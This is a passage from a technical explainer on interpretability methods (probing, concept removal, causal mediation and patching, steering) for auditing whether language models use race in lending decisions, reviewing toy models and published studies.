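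A linear probe could decode depth from the base model, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When the researchers projected out the probe's directions, accuracy on the harder versions did not fall. Distance was less clearly decodable, with a correlation of only 0.35. Removing two directions aligned with the distance probe had no effect on the base model, while removing two random directions cut accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing eight directions cut accuracy by 0.015 when they were aligned with the probe and by 0.485 when they were random. The losses from removing random directions show that the test could have detected an effect.

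The researchers also intervened on attention. At each token, an attention head scores every available token and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, which determine how much information it copies from each token. In the harder versions, the second layer's head gave over 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Masking that link, which forces its share to zero, cut accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random link.

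These models therefore depend on attention to the correct bracket and can do without the decoded depth directions at the point where the researchers removed them. A head computes its attention scores by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it might attend to, both of which are lists of numbers. When Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that the decoded directions contribute to computing attention, although other information is needed too.

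The results probably differ because of timing. The probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention head has run, so deleting a direction there would be too late to affect which bracket the head found. The evidence from queries and keys is weaker than the evidence from masking, though, because the paper compares it with the earlier removals and not with removing random directions from the same queries and keys. Removing up to half of a small head's dimensions could disrupt attention whatever those dimensions represent.

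A linear probe could identify the matching bracket's type from the final activations with perfect accuracy, and the models certainly need this information because it determines the answer. Yet projecting out the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than masking the attention link. An auditor who tried only projection could have greatly underestimated the importance of the bracket's type.

All of this evidence comes from tiny models whose tasks depend on finding one token. A decision that combines income, debts and employment history may depend on many links, so masking one of them might change the output very little.

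### How removal can miss real use

Removal can fail to change a decision because it was incomplete or because another component does the same job. Deleting *a* or *b* from the four toy lending models shows the second problem. For an applicant from group 1 with *q* = 0.6, setting the deleted copies to zero gives these scores:

| Model | Intact | Delete *a* | Delete *b* | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
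| Unused | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve |
| Used | 0.2, deny | 1.2, approve | 0.2, deny | 1.2, approve |
| Cancelled | 1.2, approve | 2.2, approve | 0.2, deny | 1.2, approve |
| Backed up | 0.2, deny | 0.2, deny | 0.2, deny | 1.2, approve |

In Backed up, deleting either copy alone doesn't change the output, because the other copy still imposes the full penalty. An auditor who tested each component separately would therefore miss that the model penalises everyone in group 1.

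Deleting *b* from Cancelled produces the opposite error. The intact model treats both groups alike, but the deletion leaves nothing to offset the penalty from *a*, so the model now rejects the applicant from group 1. Because the deletion created this discrimination, the result doesn't show that group membership affects the intact model's decisions. It does show that the model contains a penalty that *b* offsets, and this cancellation might fail on unusual inputs.

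Deleting both copies gives the right answer for all four models. In this small example, a single projection can do this if credit quality has the same average in both groups. The groups' average activations then differ only in *a* and *b*, and by the same amount, so projecting out that difference sets both copies to zero.

In a real network the copies may be at different layers or tokens. Deleting race from the last token of a mortgage application leaves the applicant's name in place, and a later attention head can copy information from the name again. Elazar and colleagues observed this kind of recovery in BERT when they removed broad parts of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the removal was in one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, the new probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. They were 17 to 46 points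 less accurate when the removal was in a later layer.

Sharma and colleagues found a backup route in one of four copies of a model they trained to match a verb to its subject. The copies started from different random points, and all four were right more than 99% of the time. In three of them, masking the second layer's link from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy collapsed only when they masked the link in both layers, because some of the information also travelled through the first layer. An auditor who had tested only the fourth copy's second layer could have concluded that the link was unimportant.

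Self-repair, which Hu and colleagues describe in larger language models, makes the problem harder. A backup component may contribute little until the main one is deleted, so it is hard to detect while the model is running normally.

One response is to delete components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs alone. Another response is to remove the attribute at every layer. *LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which applies the method to each layer in turn, so that each removal can delete whatever the previous layer reconstructed. This makes a linear backup much less likely to survive, but changing the network in many more places increases the chance of damaging something else.

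### How damage can imitate use

Removing an attribute usually removes part of anything correlated with it. Suppose average credit quality is 0.7 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The difference between the groups' average activations, in the order *q*, *a*, *b*, is now (−0.2, 1, 1), so projecting it out also changes *q*.

The toy model Unused ignores *a* and *b* and computes its score as 2*q*. An applicant from group 1 with *q* = 0.2 has activations (0.2, 1, 1) and a score of 0.4, so the model denies the loan. The projection raises *q* to about 0.39 and the score to about 0.78, so the model approves the loan. Removing the "race" direction reverses the decision even though the model does not use race, because that direction also contained some credit quality.

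A more precise method cannot avoid this completely. LEACE makes the average of every activation equal across groups, and in this example one of the activations is credit quality. If the groups differ in average credit quality, hiding group membership from every linear classifier therefore alters values that the model legitimately relies on. A random-direction control won't reveal the problem, since random directions are unlikely to be correlated with credit quality in the same way.

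It helps to estimate the direction from matched pairs of applicants who differ only in race, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that works on a similar principle. It equalises the groups' averages separately within each task label, for example among good credit risks and bad ones, and leaves the difference between good and bad risks available. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, this version recovered most of the task accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. An auditor would still need to decide which differences count as legitimate. A postcode, for example, may reflect both local house prices and race.

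### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) name and measure these two kinds of failure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the representation of the targeted property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

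To measure both, the researchers train separate "validation" probes that play no part in the intervention. After a perfect removal, a validation probe should consider every value of the property equally likely. If there are *k* possible values, completeness is

*C* = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × *d*

where *d* is the distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose that a probe for two racial groups gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 after the removal. Then *d* is 0.2, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

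Selectivity applies the same distance to another property, such as high or low income, before and after the removal:

*S* = 1 − *d* / *m*

Here *m* is the largest possible change from the starting probabilities. If the income probe moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.72 and 0.28, *d* is 0.08, *m* is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.9. The researchers average each measure over many inputs and combine the two into a reliability score, 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*), which is 0.72 in this example. The score is low if either measure is low, so an intervention that did nothing would score badly despite being perfectly selective.

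They tested six methods on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun ("keys"). INLP removes the subject's number. The other two methods shown here try to reverse it, AlterRep with linear classifiers and FGSM with a nonlinear one. Each figure is the method's best reliability score on the model's final layer:

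| Model | INLP | AlterRep | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.464 | 0.835 | 0.552 |
| GPT-2 | 0.106 | 0.427 | 0.958 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.739 | 0.717 | 0.934 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.841 | 0.597 | 0.920 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.751 | 0.519 | 0.951 |

INLP's score varied from 0.106 to 0.841, so a method that works on one model may be nearly useless on another. For every method, stronger settings made the intervention more complete but less selective. INLP and the other removal method were usually more selective than complete, which suggests that incomplete removal is a common reason for missing real use. More complete interventions changed the models' choice of verb more often.

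Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones. Their evidence is less direct for removal, because all of their nonlinear methods reverse the property rather than remove it. A linear method that reverses the property was the most reliable one on BERT's final layer. They did not test LEACE, so their scores do not show how complete its removal would be.

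In a mortgage audit, the measurements are most useful as a check before interpreting a result. If the decisions stay the same and completeness is 0.3, the test has shown very little. If the decisions change and a validation probe for income has also shifted, the change may have nothing to do with race. But selectivity covers only the properties someone chose to check, and Canby and colleagues checked one. A validation probe can also miss information that the model's later layers can use.

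A probe may also separate the groups along a different boundary from the one the model relies on. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses no probe. Its method calculates which change to the activations would most increase the probability of one word relative to another, such as "run" relative to "runs". The method scored higher on reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It is useful for controlling a model but is a poor test of whether the model uses an attribute, because each change is selected for its effect on the output. An auditor who applied it to "approve" and "deny" could reverse decisions even in a model that does not use race.

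## Tracing how much of an effect passes through the representation

Mediation analysis traces the effect of a change in the input, rather than removing the information about race to see what the model does without it. The auditor changes the name on an application, measures how far the score moves, and calculates how much of that movement passes through a particular component of the model. A component that transmits part of the effect is called a mediator.

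The method comes from research on people. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to language models and explains it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

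### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take a matched pair of applications, one with a name typical of group 0 and one with a name typical of group 1. Let *M*(*x*) be the activations that the mediator computes when the name is from group *x*. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the score when the name is from group *x* and the auditor fixes the mediator's activations at *m*. Then:

- Total effect: TE = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))
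- Natural indirect effect: NIE = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

The total effect is the difference between the two scores. The indirect effect is the change in score when the application keeps its group-0 name but the mediator is given the activations it would have if the name had changed. The direct effect is the change in score when the name changes but the mediator keeps its old activations, so none of this effect passes through the mediator.

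Nobody can observe these effects in an individual patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't. The indirect effect would even require someone who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Medical researchers have to estimate averages under assumptions. With a network, an auditor can carry out every run:

1. Run the model on the group-0 application, and save the score and the mediator's activations.
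2. Do the same for the group-1 application. The difference between the two scores is the total effect.
3. Run the group-0 application again, but overwrite the mediator's activations with those from the group-1 run. The change from the original group-0 score is the indirect effect.
4. Run the group-1 application again with the mediator's activations from the group-0 run. The difference from the original group-0 score is the direct effect.

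Steps 3 and 4 are both patching.

### Why the parts may not add up

For a group-0 applicant with *q* = 0.6, patching group-1 values into the four toy models changes the score as follows:

| Model | Total effect | Patch *a* | Patch *b* | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cancelled | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Backed up | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In Cancelled, both copies of group membership have large indirect effects, but the total effect is zero. An auditor who patched only *a* would find a penalty that no real applicant receives.

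In Backed up, the two indirect effects add up to −2, twice the total. The direct effect around *a* is also −1, because *b* still produces the full penalty when *a* stays at 0. So the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total either. The effect of each copy depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that this problem is general. When patching is used to measure one component's indirect effect, the result also includes that component's interactions with others. In a well-studied part of the language model GPT-2, this made some components look irrelevant and exaggerated the importance of others. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two. Patching between applications that differ only in a name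 should therefore distort the results less than patching between unrelated applications.

The result also depends on which application the auditor starts from. Patching group-1 values into a group-0 run tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the penalty, while patching group-0 values into a group-1 run tests whether it is necessary. In Backed up, either copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary. A group-1 applicant with *q* = 0.6 still scores 0.2 after the auditor patches *a* or *b* alone. Deleting one copy gave the same result because the group-0 value is zero.

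A model with the formula *s* = 2*q* − *a* × *b* would do the reverse, since each copy is necessary for the penalty but not sufficient. Patching one copy from a group-1 run into a group-0 run changes nothing, because the product stays at 0. Patching one copy from a group-0 run into a group-1 run removes the whole penalty.

Jin and Rinard use the version that tests necessity. In their example, rain makes office workers bring umbrellas, partly through the weather forecast. The "necessary indirect effect" of the forecast is how much less often they would bring one on a rainy day if the forecast had wrongly promised sun. In the notation above it is

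*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

This quantity and the natural direct effect always add up to the total effect. For *a* in Backed up, they are 0 and −1.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes like these. It considers redundancy very common in neural networks, citing as part of its evidence that engineers can often delete much of a trained model with little loss of performance. *Causal Interventions*, an online reference note, adds that a claim about a component's effect must specify the replacement value, because a component can matter when its activations are replaced with those from another input but look irrelevant when they are replaced with an average. An auditor should therefore patch in both directions, patch suspected copies together, and always report the total effect too. In Cancelled, *a* has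 an effect of −1 in both directions, and an auditor can tell only from the total effect that the model treats the groups alike.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used the method to study how language models associate occupations with gender. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

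The 2,873 prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect across them was 112 for the smallest standard version of GPT-2 and only 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the association came from training.

They then patched individual neurons (single activations) at the word for the profession. They also patched attention heads, using other sentences in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the same was true of about 4% of the neurons. A small group could match the total because the remaining components roughly cancelled out, with many reducing the effect and others increasing it.

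For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in the small model, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another.

Some of that gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If thousands of neurons each multiplied the ratio by a factor slightly above 1, without interacting in any other way, individual effects that summed to 4.0 would compound to about 54. This rough calculation ignores variation between prompts, and Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold with other measures. Still, an auditor can avoid the problem by measuring effects on the logarithm of the odds, where they would add instead of compounding.

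Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the occupation, so the total effect includes more than the effect of gender. Mortgage applications that differ only in the name are better matched, although a name may still suggest things other than race, such as age or social class.

### Choosing the mediator

Researchers have since applied the method to many kinds of component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Finer components can reveal more about how a model works, but there are more of them to search.

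| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It carries many kinds of information at once |
| Attention head | There are few, and each moves information between particular tokens | It usually does several jobs |
| Single neuron | A researcher can test every one | It often responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | It can capture information spread over several neurons | *n* neurons form 2*ⁿ* possible sets |
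| Direction | It often matches a human concept better | There are infinitely many, so finding one usually requires training |

Some attributes fit none of these well. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one direction to describe.

Measuring each component's effect exactly takes at least one run of the model per component. Faster methods use the model's gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but Mueller and colleagues warn that these estimates are not always accurate.

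*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, in a standard transformer with two inputs of equal length, patching a whole layer at every token always reproduces the total effect exactly. Everything after that layer depends on the input only through the layer's activations, so the result is the same at every depth. To find out where information about race travels, the auditor has to patch less than a whole layer. In the paper's example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at an early layer moved the model's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

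### Testing what a component computes

Patching between matched applications can show that a component transmits some effect of the name, but not what the component computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests what a component computes by comparing the network with a simple algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z*. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activations that supposedly hold *x* + *y* into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of patching in which the researcher uses the hypothesized algorithm to predict the result.

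Their method has three steps:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour.
2. Match each intermediate quantity in the algorithm to a location in the network.
3. Swap activations at those locations between many pairs of inputs, and check that the outputs match what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description with the same causes and effects. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

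Swapping a component between unmatched inputs can reveal information in it that a swap between matched inputs would miss. Suppose an auditor of the toy model Used believes that *a* holds only group membership. The auditor copies *a* from a group-1 applicant with *q* = 0.3 into the run for a group-0 applicant with *q* = 0.9. If the auditor is right, the score should be 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which is what Used gives. If *a* had also carried credit quality, the score would have been 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. A matched pair could not have distinguished these cases, because both applicants would have had the same credit quality.

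Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that judged the logical relation between sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and an older type of network got 46%. Using swaps, they found that BERT partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the older one.

The locations in step 2 can also be directions or larger subspaces (sets of directions). Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction or subspace so that patching along it produces the algorithm's answers. DAS can find information spread over many neurons, but it raises a problem discussed below.

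### Influential but hard to decode

A probe can decode an attribute from activations that patching shows have little effect on the output, and it can fail to decode the attribute from activations that do have an effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods in a vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and treats each tile as a token. They trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it made no errors on the test images. The model bases its answer on an extra token, CLS, which collects information from the tiles.

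One experiment used a pair of images, one with shapes A and B and the other with only A. Copying the middle-layer activations for A from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's answer from one to two, even though A is identical in both images. Copying in the other direction changed it from two to one.

In those middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the shapes' tokens. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching the tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token were already over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

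Attention could explain this. In the middle layers, later components still read from the shapes' tokens, so even a rough signal there can alter the count. By the final layers, little or nothing from those tokens still reaches CLS, so even an accurate count stored in them has little or no effect. The middle-layer signal seems rough, since patching the rectangle's token from an image with three shapes into an image with only a rectangle raised the count from one to two but never to three.

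The study tested one model and used 20 pairs of images for patching. Its probes were trained on 750 images, with 768 activations per token, so they may have failed in the middle layers partly because they had too little data. This weakness doesn't affect the evidence that decodable tokens can be inert. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in two models that both interpret and generate images. Removing decodable spatial information from the interpreting pathway did not selectively impair spatial reasoning.

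An auditor who patches only where a probe succeeds could therefore miss the places where race affects the decision. It is safer to patch across all layers and tokens, then use probes to help interpret the results.

### Dormant pathways

Layers and attention heads are part of a network's design, but a researcher can choose any direction to patch, including one that switches on a dormant pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this danger with a network that has three internal units and simply copies its input:

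*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant (always 0), so only the third carries the input's effect to the output.

Suppose the network runs on 1, and we patch in activations from a run on 5 along the direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and by 0 in *h*₂, and the patch splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each unit. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network therefore appears to store its input along this direction, although the patch left *h*₃ unchanged. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone would not have changed the output.

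The same problem arises in Cancelled. The score depends on *a* and *b* only through their difference, which is dormant because it is 0 for every applicant. Their sum differs between the groups but doesn't affect the score. Patching *a* alone makes the difference 1 and lowers the score by 1. The same arithmetic can be described as a penalty that *b* offsets or as a dormant pathway, and either way the model treats the two groups alike.

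Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit both descriptions. They think exact cancellation is less likely to be common in real models, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing a layer's weights with random numbers.

Their main example used GPT-2 on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before the name of the person John gives something to, which is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Patching this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, as mentioned earlier. When they kept only the part of the direction that could influence the layer's output, the cut fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the running list that the layers share, and the figure fell only from 140.7% to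 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They recommend searching for directions in that shared list and confirming how later components use them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units, and argue that a direction the network uses may also have a part with no effect on the output. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the direction that scored 46.7% changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues' measure can show a drop of about 50% without any change in behaviour, for example when a model's preference shrinks from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended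 the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that supplies half of the necessary shift is important.

Wu and colleagues also calculate that the check would reject *h*₃, the unit responsible for the entire effect in the three-unit network. When they keep only the part of that direction that can affect the output, they get an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch. But they don't rescale that part to length 1, as patching normally requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. So the example doesn't show that the check rejects good directions, although their broader point about disconnected parts still holds.

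The disagreement is partly about what patching is for. Wu and colleagues want to know a network's causal structure, which may include pathways that only an intervention activates. An auditor wouldn't count such a pathway as use, because the audit is about what happens to real applicants.

*Whose Effect Is It?* explains how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only when the rest pushes the output back, as *b* does in Cancelled. DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger changes. In one model, patching the trained direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state that contained it. Training the direction to match the total effect instead removed most of the excess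 in the models tested. An auditor who patches a direction should therefore also patch the whole component, and should not count any excess over the component's effect as evidence of use.

Researchers don't yet know how often dormant pathways mislead them in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless departures from normal activations and "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could tell the two apart. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which patches had depended on them.

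The researchers trained DAS on these models in a task about gendered pronouns. For the planted pathways that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from those pathways. Two standard measures of how far the patched activations were from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying these misleading successes. A better check restricted the later neurons to the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect remained.

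That check flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, which suggests that the problem may be rare there. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful patches in a grammar task, but only when the researchers blocked DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check is unreliable when a hidden pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range but produces an abnormal combination of values.

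## Adding the attribute: what a model can do and what it does

Steering tests whether adding an attribute to the activations changes the output. The effects can be large, but they depend on the size of the vector the auditor adds.

### Direction and strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the most common steering method. The steering vector *v* is the average difference in activations between two groups, like the one Tripathy and Buckmann calculated for race. While the model processes a new input, the researcher replaces its activations *h* with *h* + *αv*.

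The researcher chooses the strength *α*. At strength 1, the push is as long as the average difference between the groups, so it moves the average application with a White-associated name to the position of the average one with a Black-associated name. At strength 40, the push is forty times as long and may end where no real application lies.

In the toy lending models, the groups differ by 1 in both *a* and *b*, so steering towards group 1 adds *α* to each. The table shows the effect on a group-0 applicant with *q* = 0.6. It includes two new models. Slight has a tiny penalty for group membership, and Capped is a version of Cancelled in which the offsetting term cannot exceed 5.

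| Model | Score | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | *s* = 2*q* | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve |
| Used | *s* = 2*q* − *a* | 1.2, approve | 0.2, deny | −38.8, deny |
| Slight | *s* = 2*q* − 0.02*a* | 1.2, approve | 1.18, approve | 0.4, deny |
| Capped | *s* = 2*q* − *a* + min(*b*, 5) | 1.2, approve | 1.2, approve | −33.8, deny |

At strength 40, Used, Slight and Capped all deny the loan. But Capped treats all real applicants alike, because their *b* is never above 1, and Slight treats the groups differently only when *q* is between 0.25 and 0.26. A reversal at high strength shows that the model can be made to respond to the attribute, but whether it does so for real applicants depends on how it behaves near strength 1.

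### What Tripathy and Buckmann found

Each application in Tripathy and Buckmann's study listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Gemma-3-12B had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The model's decisions differed in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs. In 12 of these it approved only the application with the White-associated name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-associated name. The researchers concluded that the model does not use demographic information in its lending decisions.

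The length of the average difference between the groups rose from almost 0 in the model's first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann call the growth amplification. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the activations getting larger may explain much of the growth between those layers.

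They then steered the model on 100 of the pairs, using strengths from 5 to 40. Without steering, the model approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names. At strength 40, steering these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials, but steering in early or late layers had little effect. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on applications with Black-associated names, whether the model had approved or denied them.

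Two further experiments examined what the vector contains. In the first, the researchers took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. These vectors reversed decisions at lower strengths than layer 24's own vector did, and the one from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at strength 10. In the second, a placebo test, the researchers used pairs of names from the same racial group, and the resulting vectors were much shorter and much less effective.

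The results only partly carried over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two groups alike, and the internal difference grew across their layers. Steering reversed decisions in Qwen, but it worked best on applications with Black-associated names (the opposite of Gemma) and in later layers. It produced no reliable reversals in Llama. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5, a sign that the model's output had become incoherent.

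Tripathy and Buckmann conclude from the steering results that the hidden information about race is "decision-relevant". This is compatible with their conclusion about outputs only if "decision-relevant" means that the information can change decisions, not that it does so for real applicants.

### What the reversals show about real applicants

The lowest nonzero steering strength tested was 5, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of the natural difference. The name swaps are a better guide to that effect. Replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one turned 12 of about 409 approvals into denials, or 3%. At that rate, swapping names would reverse about one of the 32 approvals in the steering test, whereas steering at strength 40 reversed nearly all of them.

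Since the difference vector was about 1% as large as the activations, a push at strength 40 was about 40% as large. If the push was at right angles to the activations, it rotated them by about 22 degrees, compared with about 0.6 degrees at strength 1.

Models can respond very differently to rotations of these sizes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activations of six language models towards various directions and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect (an "activation plateau"), while larger ones had substantial effects. An auditor therefore can't estimate the effect at strength 1 by dividing the effect at strength 40 by 40.

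Larger rotations can also introduce content that the input lacks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who". Without steering, the model continued with a person interested in moving to Austin. After a rotation of 20 degrees towards "female", the person was wearing earrings, and after 30 degrees towards "poverty", they had no money for food. These changes don't show that gender or poverty shaped the original continuation.

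Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at very high strengths, a standard transformer's output depends only on the added vector and not on the input. Each layer rescales the activations before using them, so if the vector is large enough, almost nothing else remains after rescaling.

It is unclear whether strength 40 is high enough for this in Gemma. The model's decisions are consistent with it being high enough, since pushing applications with White-associated names towards the Black average led Gemma to deny nearly all of them, whatever their credit score. Tripathy and Buckmann checked for incoherence by measuring the total probability of "A" and "B", but a model that answered "B" to everything would pass that check. Testing whether the model still preferred applicants with higher credit scores after steering would be more informative.

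### Whether the vector is special

Even a large push would be informative if only the race vector had this effect. Showing that would require comparing it with other vectors of the same length. The researchers instead compared vectors at the same strength, where a longer vector pushes harder.

Vector length matters most for the placebo test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains how averaging can shorten a vector. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero, and differences that only partly disagree still lose some length. When both names in a pair are typical of White Americans, there is little reason for the first to differ consistently from the second, so most of the differences cancel. The placebo therefore gives good evidence that the model's activations distinguish the two racial groups of names. But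 the placebo vectors may have reversed fewer decisions simply because they were shorter.

The comparison between layers has the same weakness. The vectors from late layers were longer than the one from layer 24. If the vector from layer 46 was five times as long, adding it at strength 10 would change the activations as much as adding layer 24's own vector at strength 50, which is beyond the tested range. Its greater effect could come from its length rather than from a clearer signal about race.

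*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the length of the difference vector and how well steering worked. How cleanly the two groups of activations separate may be a better guide. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this separation correlate with steering success across several model families.

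A random vector of the right length would be a lenient control, as it is for removal. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from the third layer on, a model's output was more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, made by pairing texts at random, averaging the differences in their activations and rescaling the result. The model was more sensitive to a single direction, such as gender or wealth, than to a mixture of two, but there was hardly any such difference for the control directions.

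This makes it plausible that a race vector would have a larger effect than an arbitrary one. For the mortgage model, an auditor could split the applications into two arbitrary groups, take the average difference between them and scale it to the length of the race vector. If adding or subtracting the resulting vector also reversed nearly all the approvals, the original result would be weak evidence about the role of race.

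The difference between the effects of adding and subtracting the race vector is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Adding a vector that lowers the score can turn approvals into denials. Subtracting it raises the score, so it can only turn denials into approvals, even in a model that openly penalises one group. It is more surprising that subtracting the race vector reversed few of the denials for applicants with Black-associated names. Some of these applicants may have been too far below the threshold, but if steering worked equally well in both directions, a vector strong enough to reverse almost every approval should have reversed at least the borderline denials.

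Tripathy and Buckmann attribute the asymmetry to a hidden bias that works in one direction, but Capped shows the same asymmetry under steering even though it treats all real applicants alike. Adding 40 to *a* and *b* reverses every approval, while subtracting 40 changes nothing because the two terms still cancel. The opposite pattern in Qwen could mean that the two models have different hidden biases, or that the effect of strong steering on decisions has little to do with race.

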